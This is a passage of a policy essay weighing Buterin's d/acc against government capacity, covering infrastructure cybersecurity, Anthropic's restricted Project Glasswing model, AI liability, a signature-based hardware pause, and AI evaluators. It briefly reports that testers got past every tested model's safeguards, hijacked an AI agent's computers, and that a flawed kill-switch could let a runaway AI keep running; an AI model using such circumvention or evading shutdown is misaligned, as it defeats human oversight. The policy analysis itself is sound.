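But rules for buildings need competent enforcement. In 2015 Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caught from bacteria in water droplets, killed 16 people in the South Bronx. New York City responded by requiring owners to register, test and clean the rooftop cooling towers that can spread it. City inspections later fell to well under half their 2017 level. In the summer of 2025 the disease made 114 people ill in Harlem and killed seven, and investigators matched the bacteria to cooling towers at a city-run hospital and a city construction site.

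## Protecting power grids, hospitals and software

Critics of d/acc have a stronger case where protection requires everyone to take care than where one capable volunteer is enough. A neighborhood can get Legionnaires' disease from one dirty cooling tower even if a hundred others are clean. A computer network can fail in the same way if an attacker who gets in through one careless member can reach all the others.

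### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the level of a public good can depend on the smallest or largest contribution, rather than on the sum, as people usually assume. Varian applied this idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the example of a walled city. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from all the builders' combined work, on the lowest individual effort if attackers climb over the lowest point, and on the highest if there are several walls and only the tallest matters.

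| What protection depends on | Example | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Generating enough electricity during a freeze | Payments or rules that get more from everyone |
| Best effort | Finding a flaw in a shared program and writing the fix | Open-source tools, grants and prizes |
| Weakest member | Keeping intruders out of a linked network | Minimum standards, with subsidies for members who can't afford them |

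Suppose 100 hospitals share a network, and an intruder in one can reach the rest. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding a breach for a year, and breaches happen independently, the chance that all 100 avoid one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 99 of the hospitals became impossible to breach and the last had an 80% chance of avoiding one, the network's chance would also be 80%, and further spending at the other 99 would not raise it.

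Engineers can limit the damage from a breach at the weakest hospital by putting barriers between the hospitals' systems. The group would still expect about one breach a year, but the other 99 hospitals would keep working. This suits d/acc well, because each hospital can protect itself without authority over its careless neighbors.

In theory, people should free ride least when protection depends on the weakest member, because anyone who shirks loses the benefit too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experiments. But Varian shows that when members differ, the one who gets the least benefit per dollar of effort sets the level of protection for everyone, and a larger network is more likely to include someone who benefits little for the effort.

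Suppose ten linked hospitals are considering an upgrade that works only if all of them make it. It would save each hospital $30,000. Nine of them would spend $10,000 each, but the tenth would spend $60,000 because it has no IT staff. The tenth refuses, so nobody gains, although the ten together would have spent $150,000 to save $300,000. The other nine could cover the tenth's $30,000 loss for about $3,300 each and still gain about $16,700 each, but each would rather leave that to the other eight. A government could pay the subsidy out of taxes. It could also order the tenth hospital to upgrade, but that would leave the hospital $30,000 worse off.

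Lawsuits alone do not solve this, because if one hospital has to compensate the others in full for a breach, the others lose their reason to be careful, and the network needs care from all of them. Varian concludes that the law has to define an adequate level of care and hold liable only those who fall short of it. Buterin's proposal to hold owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks would probably need a similar standard, and someone with public authority would have to set it.

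### Water utilities and small hospitals

In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They targeted a model that many utilities had connected to the internet with its default password. Staff switched to manual control and the water stayed safe. Changing the password would have cost nothing, so the town needed someone to look after security more than it needed technology.

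The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. In *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026), James Lewis, a former American cyber diplomat, says that many local utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. A utility with nobody to install an open-source tool will get little use from it.

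In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to set a minimum standard by telling states to check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two utility associations joined them, and a court suspended the requirement. The agency withdrew it in October, a month before the Aliquippa attack. The agency knew what to check but lacked clear legal authority to make states check it. The utilities also complained, fairly, that the inspectors were mostly experts on water rather than computers.

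A cyberattack on one hospital can harm patients at others nearby, even if the malware doesn't spread. After ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disabled a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two neighboring emergency departments rose by about a third, and patients waited longer. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Because some of the harm from an attack falls on other hospitals, a hospital that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

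New York State has combined rules with money, as the ten-hospital example suggests governments should. In 2024 it adopted cybersecurity rules that require general hospitals to appoint a security chief, control access more strictly and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It had also set aside $500 million to help hospitals upgrade their technology. Hospitals had until October 2025 to meet most of the rules, so it is too early to know how well they work. Microsoft and Google have offered rural hospitals free or discounted security products, and several hundred hospitals signed up with Microsoft in the first year. But the companies can end these offers, and hospitals still need staff to run the products.

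Rich companies can have weak security too. In 2024 attackers got into Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. For weeks, pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not bill insurers. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, had revenue of about $370 billion the year before, so a subsidy would have been wasted on it. A rule with penalties might have helped.

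### What CISA supplied and what it lost

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, offers American infrastructure operators free security help, including much of what small operators can't afford to buy. It scans their internet-facing systems for known flaws every week, publishes a list of flaws that attackers are currently using, and sends staff to assess operators' defenses. Private operators can ignore its advice.

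Cybersecurity Dive reported that 7,791 infrastructure organizations had enrolled in the scanning service by August 2024, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Over the same period, the average time they took to fix a flaw fell from 60 days to 30. CISA's earlier analysis, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, reported that the number of known exploited flaws per enrolled organization fell by almost 20%. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because CISA was evaluating its own service, careful organizations were probably more likely to enroll, and neither figure has a comparison group.

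CISA's list of software flaws allows a somewhat better test of binding rules. Since 2021, CISA has required federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on the list by set deadlines, while other organizations can read it but don't have to act on it. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organizations to meet the deadlines. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, but the gap suggests that orders get flaws fixed on time more often than information alone does.

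By June 2025, CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, as Geller (2025) reported in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*. That autumn it stopped funding a center that had given state and local governments free security monitoring and warnings, and the center began charging for membership. In late August 2026, CISA's regional staff stopped offering six kinds of free assessment, which the agency called redundant, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. Its free vulnerability scanning continued at least into early 2026, when WaterISAC was still urging water utilities to sign up in *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet*.

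The government has since tried to rebuild part of what it cut. In September CISA was close to filling hundreds of vacancies (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). But McKay reports that the White House's proposed budget for 2027 would give the agency $386 million less than it had in 2025. In 2022 Congress had ordered a rule on reporting serious attacks, and CISA was still finalizing it, so the agency had been slow even before the cuts.

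Nobody has measured how many attacks the cuts let through. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, describes a letter in which Democratic members of Congress asked the GAO to find out, because so little is known. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. The same article traces the agency's troubles to President Trump's anger at its first director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. d/acc's supporters can fairly cite this, along with the canceled vaccine contracts, as a case of one official's views putting a whole defense at risk.

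In 2024, organizers of the hacker convention DEF CON began matching volunteer security experts with small water utilities. About 350 people offered to help for free. The project started with a handful of utilities in four states, and tens of thousands of other utilities still had no volunteer. Reaching them takes staff who keep lists, make calls and return the next year, which is roughly what CISA's regional offices did.

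### Power lines and rooftop panels

On August 14, 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility had not trimmed. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the utility's control room, the failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, and they now include requirements for tree trimming and cybersecurity. An industry body writes the rules, drawing on engineers' knowledge, and a federal regulator approves them. Violators can face large fines, so the system doesn't rely on every utility's goodwill.

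Texas left winter protection for power plants voluntary for longer. After a freeze in 2011 shut down plants, federal regulators recommended protecting equipment against frost, but many owners did not do enough. In February 2021 another freeze left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Supplying enough electricity in such a freeze depends on the total effort of all owners, and each had little reason to spend heavily on a rare event. Texas then made winter protection compulsory. The grid got through freezes in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordered blackouts, but those storms were less severe and Texas had added a lot of solar power and batteries.

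Solar power and batteries are d/acc's best answer on electricity. In *d/acc*, Buterin lists them among technologies that make people richer and more resilient. A clinic with panels and a battery depends less on how well a distant utility maintains its lines. In Puerto Rico, more than 100,000 homes installed rooftop solar with batteries after Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in 2017, and many of them kept power through island-wide blackouts in December 2024 and April 2025. The grid operator also pays owners to release stored power when supply runs short, which protects neighbors who have no battery.

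Most of those households bought or leased the equipment privately, so poorer households were more likely to go without. Congress set aside $1 billion to help vulnerable households and public buildings on the island, though in 2025 the Energy Department redirected $365 million of it to the central grid. A large hospital uses far more electricity than solar panels on its roof can supply. Federal rules already require American hospitals to have emergency power, and batteries could help them meet those rules with less diesel.

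A rooftop solar system can still depend on someone far away. In November 2024, owners in the United States found that some of their inverters, the devices that convert solar power for household use, had stopped working. Reuters later reported that somebody in China had disabled them remotely, apparently because of a commercial dispute.

### Who paid for Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, Buterin's example of resilience without heavy local infrastructure, proved useful in Ukraine. About an hour before the Russian invasion of February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister used Twitter to ask for help from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, and the first terminals arrived within days. Even given years, a government would have struggled to build anything comparable.

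But governments soon paid for much of the service. According to figures SpaceX gave the Pentagon, which CNN published in October 2022, governments and other outside donors had paid at least part of the cost of about 85% of the 20,000 terminals then in Ukraine, and about 30% of the cost of connecting them. SpaceX said it could not keep covering the rest, and the Pentagon agreed to a contract in 2023. Poland's foreign minister said in 2025 that his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service. Contracts from NASA and the US military had also helped SpaceX build its rocket business.

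SpaceX could switch the service off, and Musk made some of the decisions himself. In September 2022 he refused Ukraine's request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that same month in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The same control helped Ukraine in February 2026, when SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals, many of which Russian troops had been using.

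Starlink is therefore a poor example of decentralized defense, and Ukraine's ordinary internet is a better one. The country had many small internet providers and no dominant one, so no single strike could take it offline, and repair crews kept fixing cables under fire. A state satellite network would not by itself solve the problem of control, because a minister can turn off a service as easily as a chief executive can. Ukraine would be safest with several suppliers under different owners, and other governments could help by paying for more than one.

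### Software that a few volunteers maintain

Much of the world's software relies on open-source libraries, shared code that anyone can use. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies could have afforded to support it earlier, but they pledged several million dollars to it and similar projects only after the flaw was found.

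Open code has a real advantage in finding flaws, because one person who finds a flaw can protect everyone. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer and had then added a backdoor. Freund could find it because the code was open to inspection, but the discovery also took luck, because nobody had the job of checking.

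Volunteers who write a software fix have no power to make companies install it. In late 2021, volunteers released a repair for Log4j, a widely used logging library, within days of learning of a severe flaw. In 2024, the software company Sonatype found that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

Governments have started to help in ways that leave the code in volunteers' hands. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 to pay for work on open-source software, including Log4j, and had committed more than €20 million by late 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that sell products containing software to fix security flaws, but largely exempts volunteers who do not profit from their code. Buterin would probably like both policies, because the fund supports openness and the law puts the duty on companies that can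 afford it.

### Project Glasswing and who chose its members

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model's first finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

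Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. On tests that mostly measure attack-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 level, but those organizations were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw. So Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model, though defenders could have found many of the flaws with older models.

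The partners found serious flaws much faster than people could repair them. In a May 22 progress report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software. It had also scanned open-source projects itself and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic had a reasonable defense on both points, since many reports were only weeks old and publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But it had offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as it gave in cash to the open-source groups that had to deal with the results.

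Anthropic also decided who got protection first. Its choices were sensible, because a repair to Windows or Linux can protect billions of people. But power, water and health care were poorly represented until June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Aliquippa's waterworks would never qualify by that measure, though the maker of its controllers might.

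CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure, was not on the original list. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had no access to the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using it. CISA got full access in June, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet told the agency how to use the model.

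A public body with the same model might have published its criteria for membership and let rejected organizations appeal. It would have had more reason to include small utilities, or at least to pay somebody to install fixes for them. It might also have spent a larger share of the money on maintainers. Legislators could have questioned its choices, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had a right to an explanation. Anthropic seems to recognize some of this, since it suggested that an independent organization bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over the work.

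A real public body might easily have done worse. It would probably have taken months to agree on its criteria, and CISA was not fit to run the program in early 2026. A government also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because its spies can use them. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years. Hackers stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 other attackers used the tool in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a free patch two months earlier, but many of these public hospitals had not installed it.

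The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a more promising example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, which gave the public evidence of the danger that did not come from Anthropic. The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and already had experts in place. Deciding who may use a model is much harder than testing it, but a body that can test models competently is better placed to make that decision.

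In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access to its latest models, which security teams can apply for. Many more defenders now have a chance of getting access, but the company still decides who qualifies.

### Cheap bug finding and proven code

Buterin's supporters can reply that selection matters less once every developer can afford a good bug finder. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE's claim that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but many defenders can search at once. Customers of a security tool based on one of Anthropic's public models fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

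Automatic updates can spread one developer's repair to millions of machines, so protection depends less on the most careless user. Phones and browsers already work this way, largely without government help. But automatic updates also make users more dependent on whoever sends them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations.

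Proving code correct could reduce the need for repairs. In formal verification, programmers write a precise description of what the software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. Australian researchers published such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the central part of an operating system. The US military's research agency later paid for tests in which hackers with access to one part of a helicopter drone's computer failed to reach its flight controls on the version that ran seL4.

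Proving that the seL4 kernel's code matches its description took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines, which is why few companies have done the same. AI is greatly reducing the work that proofs require, and if that continues, small teams may be able to write software that nobody can break into in the usual ways. A proof covers only what is in the description, so it doesn't protect against a stolen password or a mistake in the description. Both seL4 and the helicopter tests relied on government research money.

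New software reaches old equipment slowly. Hospitals keep scanners for ten years or more, and many scanners run operating systems that no longer receive security updates. A rural hospital that can't afford a new scanner gains little from a proof that the newer model's code is correct. It needs someone to install a barrier between the old scanner and the rest of its network.

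## Government oversight of advanced AI

Some people expect dangerously capable AI well within ten years, while a hospital may keep an old scanner for longer than that. Buterin wrote in *d/acc* that the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay came from the AI safety community, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control. They agreed that building defenses would be a good use of the next half century, but thought AI might match human abilities within three years and become superintelligent, far more capable than any person, three years after that. In that case, they argued, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work down with laws that powerful companies would hate.

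Buterin conceded that he had offered no strategy for a scenario in which the danger from AI is high and superintelligence is perhaps five years away, beyond vague appeals not to build the riskiest kinds of AI. In that scenario, he would support laws making people liable for the damage AI does and, if that seemed too weak, building the ability to switch off most of the world's AI hardware.

The objection depends on governments being able to restrain AI sooner than engineers can protect people from it, but lawmaking is slow too. CISA has spent years on the cyberattack-reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022, and the best-known American bill on catastrophic AI risk never became law. Still, a ban on training a dangerous model can protect everyone at once, which is a large advantage over an air filter that protects only the room it is in.

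### California's SB 1047 and the military exemption

California's legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing large model. Developers would have had to take safety precautions before release and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been taken to court if they took too little care.

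Many critics called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, since even Llama 3, Meta's leading open model, probably cost less to train than the bill's threshold. He complained that legislators had "overfitted" the bill to the AI of 2024. China's DeepSeek had just trained a model close to the world's best for about $6 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also used more computing power to answer questions, which a threshold based on training cost would not count.

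DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, so it exaggerates how quickly the threshold went out of date. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency revise the bill's separate threshold for computing power every year from 2027. An agency with good engineers can keep a definition current, so overfitting is partly a problem of state capacity. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires a state department to recommend new definitions annually. But it mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is much less than SB 1047 would have required.

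Buterin also thinks that armies are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and that a government's safety laws will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The treaty banning biological weapons is another bad precedent. It had no inspectors, and in 1979, seven years after the Soviet Union signed it, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Civilian rules are still worth having because companies train the most capable models, but those rules would not cover some of the most dangerous users.

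### Who pays when AI does harm

Buterin likes liability because it is general, so a legislature doesn't have to predict which kind of model will be dangerous. Courts can make people pay for harm after it happens. He considers four groups who might be held liable.

| Who pays | Reason to choose them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide what the AI does | Some are anonymous or have little money |
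| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | They have money and influence over safety | An open model may have no deployer |
| Developers | They decide how to train and test the model | Other people can alter an open model |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | They can secure it beforehand | Many have no security staff |

Buterin thinks liability for users gives the best incentives. It would encourage companies to build tools that do what a person asks, because customers would avoid independent agents that might get them sued. It would also give companies less reason to monitor their customers or shut out whole regions. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, but he argues that the average customer of an AI company could pay something and would demand safe products. He accepts that deployers and developers should also bear some liability.

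Buterin's general principle is a "tax" on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it for the public's purposes. This exempts someone who publishes ordinary open-source code. But it could reward the worst choice with a dangerous model, since a developer might escape responsibility by releasing it to everyone. Buterin considers the problem manageable because he thinks the most powerful models will probably stay closed.

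Liability for owners of hijacked equipment is the most original of the four proposals and the closest to d/acc. If an AI attacked people through a water utility's controllers or a laboratory's machines, the owner would be liable, which would give owners a reason to improve security beforehand. But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give a small utility like Aliquippa's the money to hire an expert. Many such owners are also public bodies, and American states limit lawsuits against themselves and their towns. A legislature would have to waive that protection, define adequate care, and probably help the poorest owners meet that standard.

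Liability also gives companies too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cause more damage than they could pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on removing the risk, a thousandth of what the expected harm would justify.

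Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. American law requires the owners of nuclear power plants to carry $500 million of insurance for each site and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts also award extra damages after smaller AI accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay in advance for disasters whose damages no one could cover afterward. Juries would need a lot of expert help to judge how likely a catastrophe had been.

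Courts also have to work out who caused the harm. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware damaged companies around the world, including the drugmaker Merck. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military within eight months, but Merck and its insurers argued over who should bear $1.4 billion in losses until January 2024, about six and a half years after the attack. Some people expected superintelligence to arrive in six years. Liability could still help sooner, because companies respond to the threat of lawsuits before any court rules, but only if they believe courts will eventually find them responsible.

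Governments can make harm easier to trace. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. Judges will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, will be able to presume that a defect caused the harm. Buterin's example is Taiwan's experiment with liability for false advertising. Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law can make online platforms share the cost when they fail to deal with scam advertisements, but it also lets the digital ministry fine them, so it relies on a regulator as well as lawsuits.

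### A weekly signature for AI hardware

If liability were not "muscular" enough, Buterin would turn to a hardware pause, which would cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, so even a short delay could give people time to build defenses.

One way to prepare is to register AI hardware and verify where it is, so that governments can order its owners to turn it off. Buterin prefers a version that relies on cryptography:

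1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware.
2. Each week, three major international bodies issue digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. If any of the bodies withholds its signature, the hardware stops.

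The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could keep one army's machines running while stopping everyone else's. The bodies issuing the signatures could also be required to publish them on a blockchain to prove that everyone received them. Laptops and phones would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to create pressure against including them, though people already put up with similar checks on phones and video games.

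Buterin's rule makes pausing easy because the hardware keeps running only if all three bodies sign. Suppose that in a real emergency each body independently has a 70% chance of withholding its signature. The chance of a pause is then 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, compared with about 78% if any two signatures were enough to keep the hardware running. But if each body also has a 5% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as government pressure, the yearly chance of a needless pause is about 14% under Buterin's rule and less than 1% under the two-signature rule. His choice makes sense for someone who fears runaway AI more than blackmail, but it gives each body a lot of bargaining power.

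The system would also take years to cover enough hardware. If total computing power doubles every year and every new machine has the lock, locked machines would supply half of the total after one year, 90% after about three years and four months, and 99% after about six years and eight months. If manufacturers had begun when Buterin published the idea, they would reach 90% in the spring of 2028. Faster growth in computing power would shorten the wait. Finding the old machines and ordering their owners to shut them down would also shorten it, but Buterin's design tries to avoid that ordinary kind of enforcement.

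| Task | Who would do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the locks | Chipmakers, under government orders | A factory makes a batch without them |
| Keeping a register | National regulators | Owners hide machines |
| Controlling trade | Customs officers | Smugglers carry unlocked chips across borders |
| Inspecting sites | Inspectors with a right of entry | An army refuses to admit them |
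| Signing each week | Three international bodies under a treaty | A powerful government puts pressure on one |

Fitting the locks to chips is probably the easiest task, because a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Border control looks harder. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nuclear inspection is a useful precedent, but it depends on the inspected country's permission. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

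Chipmakers and governments may distrust Buterin's lock. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. A flaw in the lock could let an attacker shut down everyone's AI, including that of hospitals and laboratories, or let a runaway AI keep its own machines running.

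His design for the pause seems to shift the need for trust more than it reduces it. People would not have to trust a regulator to treat rivals equally, because the signatures cannot single anyone out. But they would have to trust the three bodies, the makers of the locks, and the inspectors who look for machines without them. A country with its own chip factories could still make unlocked hardware for its army, which could bring back the military exemption.

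The main alternative to Buterin's approach comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin makes a good case that this combines the dangers of a race with those of central control, and he would rather restrain everyone equally. Equal restraint is fairer, but it requires rival governments to agree before either has a decisive lead.

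He returned to the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. Buterin replied on X that it would be better to build a "pause button" for later use than to slow AI down now, Stocktwits reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. He also worried that limits on large sites could harm smaller, decentralized ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. A moratorium would leave existing data centers running and would also delay harmless uses. But officials could enforce it through building permits and power connections they already control, while several governments would need years to create Buterin's pause button.

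A pause would not last either. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, better methods would offset a 90% cut in computing power after about 27 months. Progress might slow without enough computing power for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, and expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer now.

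### What evaluators can see

A mechanism for pausing AI development is not much use unless somebody can tell when to use it. Britain has gone furthest in giving that job to a public body. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. Companies have voluntarily let the institute test models before release, but the government set it up without the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

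The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to get past protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That report and the later evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview show that a state can hire people who understand these systems, but their findings restrain a company only if it chooses to act on them.

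The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 its staff found a way to take over computers that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. But by November 2026 the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

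The standards for American testing are not public either. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that September. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether a model that passed had faced a serious test. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to give the center a basis in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's independence only if Congress also limited the White House's power to direct its findings.

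METR, a nonprofit in California, shows how much an evaluator can do outside government. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and reports how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Donors fund METR, and it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations. No official can tell it to stop publishing, but it depends on companies for access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information about the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

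Governments also know things that a nonprofit can't learn. To check whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons, testers must know which answers are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for such conversations. D/acc's supporters have good reason to want independent evaluators alongside public ones, but a nonprofit such as METR could not replace the public ones entirely.

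### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Some people building advanced AI now want governments to have much more power over it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so safety work can keep up. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a binding law might contain.

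Stanton (2026) sets out the main proposals in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or stop its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones.

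Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies, with roughly an employee's access. In *AI*, a newsletter summary of the plan, Parekh (2026) compares them to bank supervisors. But supervisors' access does not ensure that banks fix problems in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

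Amodei's most novel proposal is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He would also block training or deployment when safety had not kept pace with capability. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to hold China back. Buterin is wary of export controls because they rest on the assumption that one side can be trusted and the other can't.

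Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait. Parekh notes that the company also delayed training its next model from November until at least January and moved more than 100 additional staff to security and safety. These sacrifices make Amodei's concern more believable. But Amodei says nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because one company that defects can put everyone at risk.

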